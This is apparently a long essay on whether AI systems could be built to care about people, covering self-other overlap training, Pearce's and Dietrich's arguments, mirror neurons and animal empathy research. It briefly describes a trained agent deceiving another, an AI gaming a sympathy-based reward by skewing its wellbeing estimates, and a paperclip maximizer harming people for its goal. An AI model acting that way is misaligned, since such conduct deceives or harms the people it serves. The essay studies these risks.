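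This is a large change in behaviour with a small loss of ability, but it is weak evidence of concern. A thief asked which room they would recommend to themselves will name the one with the valuables. Training the model to process the question about Bob in the same way should produce the same answer for Bob, whether or not the model cares about his welfare.

In the burglary scenarios, Bob always has the same goal as the model, so a better test would give him a different one. If he wanted the cheap item, a model that cared about him would send him to it, while a model that had only merged the two questions might still send him to the expensive one.

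Carauleanu and colleagues also trained small agents in a game where a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal and a red agent follows it. The blue agent had learned to lure the red one to the wrong landmark. This time the "self" case was the blue agent with the red one out of sight, and the "other" case was the same situation with the red one in view. After training to make its activations more alike in the two cases, the blue agent behaved much like an honest one. But an agent that responds the same way whether or not anyone is there will also go straight to the goal, so the blue agent may have stopped deceiving the red one by ignoring it.

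Even the claim that training changed the models' representations needs qualifying. In Gemma, the average overlap across one major type of layer didn't change, and Carauleanu and colleagues found an increase only when they looked at another type. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) criticizes the method for being driven mainly by intuition and for depending on correctly identifying which activations represent self and other. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple, and suggest training models to represent their own preferences and the user's more similarly. That would be closer to concern, but it would need to be tested in cases where the two sets of preferences conflict.

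### Whether sympathetic machines would be better than us

Some people hope for machines that care more reliably than humans do. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, the philosopher Dietrich argues that evolution left us with strong preferences for our relatives and our own group, and that these preferences cause much of the harm we do. A machine needn't inherit them. He thinks moral growth consists in what he calls the Copernican turn, which is realizing that other people are like you and concluding that they matter because you do. Humans haven't finished making this turn in 200,000 years, but Dietrich expects that machines with sympathy would complete it instantly.

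The part about evolution is plausible. With Byrnes's circuit, for example, a designer might be able to leave out the setting for friend or enemy, which would also remove the pleasure in an enemy's pain.

The Copernican turn is less convincing as a way to build sympathy. Dietrich accepts that concern doesn't follow from intelligence, since many intelligent people are evil, but he also says that the turn produces sympathy. The con artist on the hospital ward knows that the patient has hopes and fears, but doesn't conclude that they matter. A person needs some further mechanism to get from "others are like me" to "others matter", and Dietrich doesn't describe one.

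He also concludes that once we have built such machines, we should bring about our own extinction. That doesn't follow from the machines being better than us, just as the existence of saints doesn't mean ordinary people ought to die out. A machine that had completed the turn would presumably give some weight to our wish to go on living.

A crude version of sympathy could also do a lot of damage. If an AI's reward depended on how people seem to feel, anyone who could fake tears could manipulate it. The AI might also look for shortcuts to making people seem happy. Byrnes notes that sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, and that the wish for approval is what usually stops them. He also cites Blake Lemoine, who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA, as an example of sympathy for something that may not warrant it.

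We also feel more sympathy for whoever has our attention. Suppose a nurse can help only one of two patients. Helping the one sobbing by the door would do 1 unit of good, and helping the one lying quietly at the far end of the ward would do 5. If the nurse's sympathy responds fully to the first patient but only a tenth as much to the second, the nurse will feel more drawn to help the sobbing patient, by 1 to 0.5. Byrnes thinks this sort of trade-off is the main truth in Paul Bloom's book *Against Empathy*.

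A designer could respond by basing the reward on a careful estimate of how everyone is really doing. That would help with the tears and the quiet patient, but the estimate would come from the AI's own learned model of the world, and the AI would get more reward if that model overestimated how well people were doing. The exploitation of caring agents is probably easier to prevent. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma had only two moves, and one of them gave the partner everything. With more options, an agent could care about someone and still protect itself, as a nurse can care about a dishonest patient without giving him access to her bank account.

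## The view that full understanding brings caring

On Nichols's and Byrnes's accounts, an engineer would have to add concern to a machine that already understood people. David Pearce, a philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks a machine without concern for people wouldn't fully understand them.

Pearce's argument in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) depends on the claim that what it feels like to burn your hand is a fact about the world, just as the temperature of the stove is. In a talk quoted in Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence*, he compares such facts to the rest mass of the electron. On this view, a mind that could predict every scream in a burns unit but had no idea what a burn feels like would be ignorant of something real, and Pearce says that a superintelligence is by definition not ignorant.

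Pearce illustrates this knowledge with *mirror-touch synaesthesia*, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone touch another person. He imagines a superintelligence with a much more general version of this ability, which would let it take up every creature's point of view as fully as its own. He argues that such a mind couldn't wantonly hurt anyone because it would feel the pain itself. We can hurt people because each of us feels like the centre of the world. Evolution favoured this illusion, which Pearce regards as both an intellectual and a moral failing.

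Pearce expects such a mind to care about everything that can feel, without being especially fond of humans. He doubts that it would want violent, meat-eating apes like humans to stay as they are. It might rearrange a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel". So even if Pearce is right, a caring superintelligence could still end humanity in its present form.

### What synaesthetes feel and do

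Pearce's own example is a synaesthete who sees you cut yourself and feels a stab of pain. Researchers call this mirror-pain synaesthesia, and it seems to be much more common than mirror-touch. About 20 percent of people report it, according to *Vicarious pain is an outcome of atypical body ownership*. In *The relationship between Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia and Empathy*, Ward, Schnakenberg and Banissy showed 283 students 14 videos of someone touching a person's face or hands, and only about 2 percent of the students felt a touch themselves during at least half of the videos.

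If feeling what others feel is a kind of knowledge, mirror-touch synaesthetes should understand people unusually well. The evidence is mixed. Banissy and Ward, in *Mirror-touch synesthesia is linked with empathy*, studied ten mirror-touch synaesthetes, who scored higher than other people on questions about picking up feelings but not on questions about predicting thoughts. Ward and colleagues later found similar results, and also found that synaesthetes were better at reading emotions from faces. But Baron-Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*, tested the largest sample up to that time and found no advantage. The studies are hard to compare because they used different criteria for who counts as a synaesthete.

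The sensations can also leave out what matters to the other person. People who watch somebody scratch often start to feel itchy, but the mirror-touch synaesthetes in Ward and colleagues' study tended to report a touch instead of an itch. Many of them also felt a weaker sensation when they saw a finger touch a dummy or a fan, objects that presumably have no point of view.

There is better evidence that synaesthetes are generous. In *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes* (2024), Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues showed women what the women believed was live video of another participant getting electric shocks or blows from a belt. In each round, a woman got six credits, worth ten cents each, and could give some up to make the next shock or blow milder. The 13 who said they had mirror-pain experiences gave up 3.32 credits on average, and the 18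 others gave up 1.94. Scores on an empathy questionnaire didn't explain the difference.

But the women also had to watch the next shock or blow. A woman who expected to feel it could have been paying to spare herself, like Batson's distressed onlooker who could not leave. Ioumpa and colleagues say that future experiments could test for this motive. It is less likely to explain an earlier result in *Enhanced self reported affect and prosocial behaviour* (2019), where synaesthetes gave away more money in a game that did not involve pain.

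*Atypical emotion sharing in individuals with mirror sensory synaesthesia* (2024) reports a less encouraging result. Twenty synaesthetes and 34 other people watched videos of people telling upsetting stories from their own lives, and rated from 0 to 10 how upset they felt and how upset the storyteller seemed. In the second half of the stories, the synaesthetes' two ratings differed by only 0.4 points on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. Yet when everyone recorded a message to the storyteller, the synaesthetes used fewer phrases such as "that sounds awful". The researchers suspect that people who have trouble separating their own feelings from someone else's find it harder to respond to that person.

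Counting phrases is a crude way to measure kindness. The synaesthetes also had more autistic traits, which the comparison of messages didn't account for. The storytellers had rated their own feelings too, and the synaesthetes' feelings were no closer to those ratings than anyone else's, which is more of a problem for Pearce. The synaesthetes shared the feelings they attributed to the storytellers, which may not have been the ones the storytellers had.

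Researchers have two main explanations of mirror-touch synaesthesia. One is that the brain areas for bodily sensation are overactive, and the other is that synaesthetes have trouble telling themselves from other people. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch* treats the two as compatible. If the second explanation is even partly right, mirror-touch is an odd model for perfect knowledge, because it involves a mistake about whose experience it is.

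### Simulation and moral judgement

Simulation theorists had already linked understanding to morality in a more modest way. In a 1992 address to the American Philosophical Association, published as *Empathy, Mind, and Morals*, Goldman argued that empathy is important to moral theory as well as to the philosophy of mind. In *Sympathy, simulation, and the impartial spectator*, Gordon (1996) returned to the eighteenth-century idea that moral judgement grows out of sympathy. Adam Smith had written that when our brother is on the rack, we learn what he feels only by imagining ourselves in his place. Nanay points out in *Adam Smith’s concept of sympathy and its contemporary interpretations* that philosophers have since treated this as an early version of simulation theory.

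Smith thought you could imagine someone's feelings without taking their side. Suppose a colleague is furious because somebody took his parking space. You put yourself in his place, see what the fury is like, and decide that he should calm down. For Smith, you approve of a feeling if you find that you would share it in the same situation. His "impartial spectator" is an imagined onlooker who makes this judgement without favouring anyone. Simulation gives the spectator a feeling to judge, but a mind could have the ability to simulate feelings without the ability to judge them.

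### Knowing, feeling and being moved

Pearce's argument involves three things that a mind might have:

1. It knows *that* someone is suffering.
2. It knows *what the suffering is like*.
3. It is *moved to stop it*.

A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know that a patient with one is in agony. If the doctor later gets one, they learn what it feels like, but that doesn't settle whether they will hurry to fetch painkillers for the next patient.

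Pearce agrees that knowing someone is suffering doesn't bring caring. He says that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. He claims that knowing what the suffering is like does bring caring, but ordinary life seems to be full of counterexamples. A student who went through a brutal initiation knows exactly what it was like, and may put the next year's students through the same thing.

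The early twentieth-century German philosopher Max Scheler gave a stronger counterexample in *The Nature of Sympathy*, where he distinguished cruelty from brutality. A brutal person disregards what others feel, but a cruel person has to grasp it, because he enjoys the victim's pain. The more vividly he senses that pain, the more he enjoys the torture, and he would be disappointed to learn that the victim was under anaesthetic. Scheler concluded that one can grasp another's feeling without sympathizing with it.

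Pearce could answer that neither the student nor the torturer feels the victim's pain *as their own*, and that they would stop if they did. That is a fair reply, but it makes the second item on the list much more demanding. Knowing what a kidney stone is like doesn't normally require currently having one, since the doctor still knows a year later, when nothing hurts. Pearce's argument would now require a mind that feels the pain whenever it thinks about the person who has it.

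Even an AI that felt your pain as its own might still hurt you. People put up with their own pain to earn a marathon medal or get a tattoo, so a mind that wanted something badly enough could put up with yours as well. Pearce says only that it wouldn't hurt you *wantonly*, and an AI that hurts people to get more paperclips has a reason. It would also have a motive to stop feeling the pain, perhaps by no longer thinking about you. Pearce could reply that the AI would then no longer fully understand you, but this wouldn't stop it from making the change.

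### What "full-spectrum" builds in

Pearce describes a *full-spectrum superintelligence* and gives six provisional requirements for it. It must combine its perceptions into a unified picture of the world, have something like a self, read minds, tell the important from the trivial, reason within many kinds of conscious experience, and have the abilities that IQ tests measure.

The argument relies heavily on the fourth requirement. A mind that understood agony perfectly but considered it trivial would fail this requirement, and so wouldn't count as full-spectrum. Pearce admits that people disagree enormously about what matters, but if suffering is important, the definition already includes some of the caring. Without this requirement, the argument needs the disputed claim that nobody can represent pain fully without being moved by it.

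G Gordon Worley III made a related objection in a comment on *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, an online excerpt from Pearce's paper. He thought the argument assumed that a superintelligence would model others with the machinery it uses for itself, as humans do, and saw no reason to expect empathy if it didn't. The site's host replied that a mind that works differently isn't full-spectrum, because it can't understand every point of view from the inside. The host added that an AI with no experiences at all could still take over the world, and that the argument is no reason to stop worrying about such an AI.

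This reply saves the argument but makes it less relevant to AI risk. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer can be as dangerous as he says without being full-spectrum. Pearce himself describes an unconscious machine that might fill the universe with bliss or with misery without understanding the significance of either.

He also cautiously suggests something that doesn't depend on the definition, which is that a machine without experiences would be bad at predicting creatures who think and talk about theirs, so cunning humans could outwit it. Language models are evidence against this. They have since learned to predict how people talk about pain from what other people have written about it, and unless the models are conscious, they did so without experiencing pain.

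Pearce's best answer is that the awfulness of agony is part of what agony is like. On this view, a mind that represented every other detail of a burn but registered it as neutral would have misrepresented the burn. Pearce also thinks the mind can't dismiss pain because it is somebody else's. Few people think next Tuesday's toothache will be less bad because it isn't happening today, and he thinks the fact that a pain is happening to someone else is no better a reason to discount it. In his view, once a mind sees through the illusion that it is the centre of the world, it has as much reason to stop another's pain as its own.

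This argument is serious, and it may well show that ordinary selfishness is in some way irrational. It works best on a creature that already avoids its own pain and has to explain why it ignores everyone else's. But the paperclip maximizer isn't selfish. It would melt itself down if that produced more paperclips, so making it less self-centred would change nothing. It could also accurately represent a burn as awful *for the person who has it* and still choose its actions by counting paperclips. Pearce would say that it had missed something. Perhaps it would have, but nothing in how it chooses would lead it to look for what it had missed.

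### Becoming good by being clever

In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall argues that people have become better over the centuries mostly because they have become smarter, and that AIs will go further in the same direction. This reason for optimism could apply even to machines that feel nothing. Hall scarcely mentions shared feeling in the book's twentieth chapter, "The Age of Virtuous Machines", and he even counts it as an advantage that AIs could do without strong emotions such as anger.

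He argues that lying and stealing help you only in the short run, and that the smarter you are, the more likely you are to see this. He points out that criminals tend to have lower IQs, and that countries where the rule of law has broken down are poor. He thinks an AI would have even more reason to be honest than a clever human, because it might live forever, and "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". It could also learn from the experience of many other AIs and master everything people have written about ethics and game theory.

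Hall doesn't rely on intelligence alone. He says an AI built without a conscience would be a superhuman psychopath, and he expects somebody to build one. He wants developers to start with traits that an AI would have little reason to discard as it improved itself, such as an understanding of economics and the ability to prove it can be trusted. But an AI could have both of these traits without caring about anyone, and it could use them to decide whom it needs to treat well.

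His argument that AIs will go on trading with us has the same weakness. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him 12 widgets for all eight. You end up with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets 12 widgets for eight hours' work, when making them himself would have taken 12 hours. You both gain, even though you are better at making both goods.

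This shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not that it is better than taking his workshop. The trade saves you half an hour a day, enough time to make four widgets. If you were an AI and could run a copy of yourself in Joe's workshop, the copy would make 64 widgets a day. Hall sees part of the problem. He warns that AIs may differ in ability far more than people do, which could remove the pressure to return favours.

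## Do humans read minds by simulating them?

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim, made in *Sympathetic Minds* on Read the Sequences, that brains are so complex that the only way to simulate one is to force a similar brain to behave similarly. Researchers have been testing more modest versions of this idea since the 1990s, and it seems to be right about some kinds of mindreading and wrong about others. People probably recognize a disgusted face partly by using their own capacity for disgust. But to work out what somebody believes or has forgotten, they seem to rely at least partly on a theory of how minds work.

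### Mirror neurons

In the late 1980s, Giacomo Rizzolatti's team in Parma, Italy, was recording from single cells in F5, an area of the macaque monkey brain that helps control movement. Some cells fired when the monkey grasped an object with either hand, so they seemed to relate more to the action's goal than to particular muscles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the team discovered by luck a few years later that some of these cells also fired when a monkey sat still between trials and watched an experimenter grasp the next object to set it out.

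The team named them mirror neurons. In the most detailed early study, from 1996, they made up 17 percent of the cells sampled in that part of F5. They didn't respond to the sight of food alone, or to someone miming a grasp.

In 1998 Vittorio Gallese of the Parma team and the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that mirror neurons might be part of how simulation works in the brain. When you see a hand reach for a cup, your motor system enters a state like the one that would make you reach for it yourself, and you can use that state to work out what the other person is trying to do.

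People now use the term "mirror neurons" in two ways. Strictly, it covers only cells that respond to actions such as grasping, mostly in areas that control movement. But many people also use it for any part of the brain that responds both to one's own pain or disgust and to somebody else's. The distinction matters because we may learn little about pain from evidence about grasping.

The theory's best-known critic is the cognitive scientist Gregory Hickok. His 2009 paper *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* argued that a cell can respond to an action without helping the animal understand it. Other cells in F5 respond when a monkey sees an object it could grasp, such as a peanut. Researchers think these cells help prepare a movement, not that the monkey uses them to recognize the peanut. Mirror neurons might also help prepare movements, while another part of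 the brain recognizes the action. Hickok suggests the superior temporal sulcus, where cells respond to many kinds of seen action but don't appear to fire when the monkey itself acts.

The obvious test is to disable F5. Researchers who did this found that monkeys had trouble grasping, but nobody had reported that the monkeys also had trouble understanding others' grasps. Rizzolatti and a colleague thought the test wasn't feasible, partly because other mechanisms can also recognize actions. Hickok replied that if those mechanisms exist, we have less reason to think mirror neurons do the recognizing.

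He also described a 2007 experiment on people. Watching someone move an index finger normally makes the muscle in one's own index finger easier to activate, which researchers had taken as a sign of a human mirror system. The experimenters trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and the other way round. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move had more effect on the little finger. Presumably these people could still tell the two fingers apart, so the training had changed their mirror response without changing their understanding.

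Hickok's evidence from patients with brain damage is more mixed. One patient scored 20 percent at recognizing actions but 100 percent at using objects, and others could recognize actions much better than they could perform them. But in a study of 37 patients, those who were worse at using objects also tended to be worse at recognizing mimed actions, with a correlation of 0.58. So the motor system may help people recognize actions even if they can recognize them without it.

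In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur reviewed the next decade of experiments. They concluded that the brain areas thought to contain mirror neurons help with fairly basic tasks, such as telling one type of grip from another, but not with inferring what the person intends. They also found that mirror neurons get their properties largely from ordinary associative learning. A baby who watches its own hand whenever it grasps something comes to associate the sight with the movement.

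Some newer work gives mirror areas a larger role. Critics had long objected that the same grasp can serve many purposes, so imitating it wouldn't reveal which one the person has in mind. Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2018), in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, scanned 21 people while they watched someone reach for an object either to drink or to pour. Areas usually assigned to the mirror system represented the purpose without any other clues, apparently from small differences in the movement. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 2020 study in which temporarily disrupting one such area, the inferior parietal lobule, made people worse at attributing intentions to actions. This is stronger evidence than a brain scan because it tests what the area does.

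Part of this disagreement comes from the phrase "action understanding". Catmur (2014), in *Unconvincing support for role of mirror neurons in “action understanding”*, points out that researchers have used it to mean perceiving an action, identifying its immediate goal, or working out a person's intention in context. On the most favourable reading, the newer studies show that mirror areas can distinguish drinking from pouring. Nobody has shown that these areas could reveal why a patient who is really worried about the bill complains about the anaesthetic.

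Much of the human evidence is also indirect. Researchers have occasionally recorded from single cells in surgical patients, and a 2010 study of this kind found some cells that responded both when patients performed an action and when they saw someone else perform it. But many studies instead measured *mu suppression*, a weakening of a brain rhythm recorded from the scalp. *The interpretation of mu suppression as an index of mirror neuron activity* (Hobson and Bishop, 2017) found that such studies had largely failed to produce robust evidence that mirror neurons contribute to social abilities.

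Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) describes how mirror neurons dropped out of scientific discussion after years of hype and a hostile backlash. Yudkowsky wrote about them in 2009, when they were still very fashionable, and his argument loses some support without them. But the argument doesn't depend on them, because a brain might imitate another by reusing something other than its motor system. Brains do reuse their own machinery in some ways. For example, some patients with brain damage don't notice the left half of what is in front of them and also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. But imagining a scene isn't the same as reading somebody's mind.

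### When people lose an emotion

The evidence for simulation is better for emotions. In a 2003 experiment, Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and while they inhaled foul smells. The same region, the left anterior insula, responded especially strongly in both cases. Other researchers have found similar overlaps for pain and touch.

The overlap could arise because we use our own disgust to recognize other people's, or because we recognize the face first and feel disgusted as a result. If we do use our own disgust, people who lose the emotion should also have trouble recognizing it in others. In 2005, Goldman and Sripada described several such *paired deficits*, in which the same person has trouble both feeling an emotion and recognizing it in faces.

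According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disease, often find it hard both to feel disgust and to recognize it in a face, even though their perception is good enough for the task and they still know what disgust is. A theory-theorist would have to explain why that knowledge doesn't help them. The disease damages several parts of the brain, so the two problems could have separate causes, but simulation theory predicted that they would occur together.

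Yet the same patients can still attribute disgust when they have visual clues other than a face. For example, they could presumably work out how a man felt if they saw him find a maggot in his apple. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concluded in 2013 that people use simulation to recognize disgust in faces but also need some theory.

This case suggests that humans do recognize some feelings in others by having those feelings themselves, as Yudkowsky thought. It also suggests that people who have trouble having a feeling can sometimes identify it in others by another method, which Yudkowsky thought humans couldn't do. However, these patients presumably felt disgust normally for years before they became ill, and may have learned then what disgusts people. An AI that had never felt disgust would have to learn this in some other way.

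### Mistakes that simulation explains, and mistakes it doesn't

Simulation theorists expect people to make egocentric mistakes often, because it takes effort to keep one's own knowledge out of a simulation, which Goldman calls *quarantining* it. Ana would make such a mistake at the chessboard if she let her knowledge of the trap affect her simulation of Ben.

Humans do read minds by simulating them. Adults and children tend to assume that other people know what they themselves know, a mistake psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. Goldman counts such egocentric errors as evidence for simulation, and even Saxe, who argued against simulation theory in 2005, agrees that it explains them easily. The errors don't prove that people simulate, because someone who reads minds by applying a theory also has to guess what the other person knows, and may use their own knowledge as a first guess.

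Saxe's argument is about a different kind of mistake, in which nearly everyone errs in the same direction. For example, many people expect someone who slides down a spiral waterslide to keep curving after leaving the end, but the rider actually goes straight. If people made such predictions with a small model of the slide, they might place the model badly, but their errors would fall on both sides of the right answer. A shared error in one direction probably means that they are applying a false theory of motion. Saxe looked for errors of this kind in the way people think about minds.

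In one experiment, a four-year-old and an adult both watch as somebody takes a bead, hidden from view, from a dish of red and green beads and puts it in a bag. Only the child is told that the bead is green. The child is then asked what colour the adult thinks it is. A child who simulated the adult correctly would say that the adult doesn't know, and one who failed to keep their own knowledge out of the simulation would say "green". Most of the children said "red". Saxe suggests that they were applying an oversimplified rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. The children weren't guessing at random, because none of them chose yellow, the colour of the beads in a second dish.

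Adults also make errors of this kind. In one study, husbands and wives rated how responsible they were for good and bad events in their marriage, then predicted their spouse's ratings. They took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but expected their spouse to claim more of the credit and less of the blame. If they had simulated their spouse with their own mind, they should have predicted ratings as even-handed as their own. Students who had never met the couples made even more cynical predictions.

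In other situations people expect too much of each other. Saxe thinks this is why Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are so surprising. Most of us don't expect ordinary people to obey an experimenter who tells them to give a stranger what they believe are dangerous electric shocks. If we could simulate the participants accurately, we wouldn't be surprised.

Simulation theorists can reply that we start from the wrong inputs. Nearly everyone who imagines Milgram's laboratory leaves out the pressure of the man giving the orders, so nearly everyone errs in the same direction. That seems a good answer for Milgram, but it works less well for the beads, because it doesn't explain why a child who knows that the bead is green would feed "red" into the simulation. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* argues that simulation theory can account for the pattern of both the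 adult errors and children's mistakes about false beliefs.

Simulation also has difficulty explaining how we recognize that someone has forgotten something. Saxe (2009) describes a man who stops at the gym on his way to work on Monday, finds it closed, and remembers that it is a national holiday. We understand at once that he had forgotten. But forgetting a holiday doesn't feel like anything, so an observer has no feeling to share. We could still simulate his plans by pretending that it is an ordinary Monday. To recognize that he has forgotten, though, we need some idea of what forgetting is, and the simulation doesn't obviously supply one.

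Brain scans also suggest that thinking about beliefs is a fairly separate activity. Saxe's 2005 paper describes areas, including the temporo-parietal junctions on both sides of the brain, that respond when people read about a character's true or false beliefs. These areas don't respond to stories about hunger or tiredness, and they aren't the ones usually assigned to the mirror system. Saxe also suggested a way to test whether mirror neurons track beliefs. An experimenter sees an apple on a table, a screen then hides it, and a monkey watches someone take it away without the experimenter noticing. The test is whether the monkey's mirror neurons fire when the experimenter reaches for the missing apple.

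### Why many researchers accept a mixture

Each theory has trouble with something the other explains well. Theory-theory doesn't easily explain why people who lose the ability to feel disgust also stop recognizing it in faces, and simulation theory doesn't easily explain the red bead. This is largely why many researchers now hold *hybrid* theories, in which people both theorize and simulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called this the consensus view in its 2017 revision, but added that the evidence didn't establish how much each method contributes.

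Theory can help set up a simulation as well as correct its result. The night nurse might know that patients are often embarrassed to talk about money, and so imagine facing a ruinous bill as well as an operation.

Hybrid theorists disagree about whether people rely mainly on theory or on simulation. In 2003, Nichols and Stich proposed that people rely mainly on a tacit theory and supplement it with simulation. Goldman and Heal give simulation the main role. Nichols and Stich also suggested a rule of thumb that people are probably simulating when they read minds accurately and probably aren't when they read them inaccurately. Saxe rejects this because a theory can also be right most of the time. For example, the folk theory of motion works well enough for falling apples, even though it fails on the waterslide.

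The weakness of hybrid theories is that they can explain almost any result after the fact, by attributing correct answers to simulation and strange mistakes to theory. Goldman says that mindreading is "often" based on simulation, but declines to say how often. A hybrid theory is more informative if it predicts which method people will use for what, as Barlassina's does for faces and other visual clues. The evidence so far suggests a rough division, with more simulation for emotions such as disgust and fear, and more theory for beliefs and knowledge. Heal would divide them differently, because she thinks we simulate other people's reasoning, which is mostly about what they believe.

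### What is left of the AI argument

If any version of the hybrid view is right, Yudkowsky was wrong that a person can understand another brain only by imitating it. Four-year-olds who think that someone who doesn't know a fact must be wrong about it are using a poor hypothesis about minds, which they eventually replace with a more accurate one. Some of that improvement, though, might come from the brain maturing rather than from evidence.

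Correcting this mistake gives some support to his conclusion that an AI could model people without imitating them. The support is limited because humans who use a theory of minds also have a human mind, and may have relied on it to learn the theory. Evidence that humans always read minds by simulating them wouldn't have refuted his conclusion, since they might do so only because they have a suitable brain.

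Yudkowsky's explanation of human sympathy starts from imitation, and Saxe's evidence is compatible with that starting point. Sympathy, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is mostly a response to feelings. To explain why we wince at someone's injury, he needs us to read pain and fear partly by having something like them ourselves, and these are among the states for which simulation has the best support. He can accept that we use a theory to understand that a man has forgotten a holiday. This doesn't establish his further claim that evolution built sympathy on top of imitation.

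A mixture would also help explain the con artist on the hospital ward. Someone who sees fear in the patient's face may feel a little of it too, while someone who works out from the patient's insurance papers that the bill will be ruinous could learn as much about what the patient fears without feeling any of it. If so, the same person could share another's feelings in some cases and only understand them in others, depending on what they were trying to find out and how.

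Either simulation or a theory of minds could explain why people expect AIs to be like humans. A theory would lead to the same mistake because we learned or inherited it in a world where nearly all the minds worth predicting were human. The finding that people imagine God or a giant computer doing one thing at a time fits either explanation.

An experiment might show whether people predict an AI's behavior by simulating it or by applying a theory. If they simulate it, people who would want revenge after an insult should be more likely than placid people to expect an AI to want revenge. If they apply a theory, their predictions should depend more on what they think people in general are like. But vengeful people may also think everyone else is vengeful, so the experimenters would have to ask participants separately how vengeful they think other people are.

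## Did sympathy evolve from prediction?

People seem to recognize some feelings in others partly by having those feelings themselves, but this doesn't explain how they came to do so. According to the 2009 post on Read the Sequences, brains first imitated each other to predict each other, and sympathy came later. Frans de Waal and others think instead that one animal's distress upset other animals long before any of them could work out what another knew or wanted.

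### Parents first

In *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism*, de Waal (2008) argues that sensitivity to others' distress probably began with parental care. A bird or mammal that became uneasy when its young cried would have fed and warmed them more reliably than an indifferent parent, and left more descendants. Once animals reacted to the distress of their young, they could react to the distress of others too.

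De Waal compares the result to a Russian doll. The innermost doll is *emotional contagion*, in which one animal catches another's state. A whole flock takes off because one bird is startled, though the rest may not know what startled it. The next doll is concern, in which an animal also partly understands the other's situation and tries to improve it, as when a chimpanzee puts an arm around the loser of a fight. The outermost doll is perspective-taking. At Arnhem Zoo, a chimpanzee called Krom spent over ten minutes trying to pull out a tire that held water but hung behind six or more others. After she gave up, a seven-year-old chimpanzee she had once looked after removed the tires one by one and carried the last one to her without spilling the water.

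In this model, perspective-taking makes help more accurate, but the motive to help comes from the inner dolls. De Waal writes that, without the shared feeling, perspective-taking "could just as easily lead to torture as to helping".

Stephanie Preston, who had proposed the perception-action model with de Waal, traced altruism to offspring care in a 2013 paper. A mother rat carries stray pups back to the nest, and she doesn't need to know what a pup believes to do this. Preston argued that people reuse much the same brain circuits when they rush to help a stranger, which would explain why they respond most readily to someone helpless and in immediate need. A female rat that has never had pups tends to avoid them at first but usually starts to look after them after some days in their company, so the same cry can repel her at first and attract her later.

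Yudkowsky also guessed that sympathy might have started with mothers, so he and de Waal mostly agree about whom it was for. But in Yudkowsky's version, the mother was imitating her child before its distress began to hurt her, while in de Waal's, the child's cry was unpleasant to her from the start.

### Sympathy as a guide to trading favours

Parental care doesn't explain why helping an unrelated adult would benefit the helper. The biologist Robert Trivers gave the classic answer in 1971. Suppose a drowning man has a 1 in 2 chance of dying if nobody helps. If a rescuer jumps in, there is a 1 in 20 chance that both drown, and otherwise both survive. If their roles are later reversed and the rescued man returns the favour, each will have faced two risks of 1 in 20 instead of one risk of 1 in 2.

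The trade fails if the rescued man doesn't return the favour. Trivers thought that several human emotions evolved to manage such exchanges, including gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats. Sympathy makes people help, and they feel more of it the worse off someone is, even if they hardly know him. Help therefore tends to go where it does the most good relative to what the helper gives up. To feel sympathy, the helper has to judge how badly off the other person is, but doesn't have to imitate him.

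Trivers was explaining why selection favoured sympathy, not what a sympathetic animal wants. De Waal compares sympathy to sex, which evolved for reproduction, though animals presumably don't have offspring in mind. He also cites an adult male chimpanzee who died trying to save an infant from a zoo moat. Chimpanzees can't swim and are terrified of water, so it is hard to believe he was calculating future favours. The weak paperclip maximizer does calculate them, and it stops helping its wire supplier when the calculation changes. In animals, selection favoured sympathy over many generations because it was beneficial, but the resulting motive can outlast the benefit.

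### Comparing species

Nobody can observe the order in which these abilities evolved, so researchers compare living species. De Waal reports that apes often console the losers of fights but monkeys almost never do. Macaque mothers don't comfort even their own young after a fight. Apes also show some perspective-taking, but monkeys probably don't.

This evidence supports de Waal's order less than it seems to. Contagion seems to be old, since it occurs in mice and pigeons. But if apes have both consolation and perspective-taking and monkeys have neither, concern may have arisen together with better mindreading, not before it. A defender of the 2009 story could add that researchers discovered mirror neurons in macaques, which don't console each other.

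Evidence from rodents makes this defence harder to sustain. In 2016, James Burkett and colleagues, including de Waal, found that prairie voles groom a familiar partner more after it has received shocks out of their sight. Few people would say that voles understand much about other minds. Most of the evidence, though, comes from rats.

### Pain cells in rats

Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, used implanted probes to record from this region in 17 rats. In people, the region is active both when they are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. Each rat watched another rat get shocks to its feet and, in other sessions, felt a painful laser on its own paws or tail or heard a tone it had learned to fear.

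Carrillo and colleagues could follow 84 cells through all the sessions, and 59 of them responded to the other rat's shocks. Of these, 28 also responded to the rat's own pain, compared with about three expected by chance. Only three of the 28 also responded to the frightening tone, so most of these cells weren't just responding to anything alarming. In a separate group of rats, the team silenced the region with a drug. These rats froze less than untreated rats when they saw another rat being shocked, but just as much when they heard the tone.

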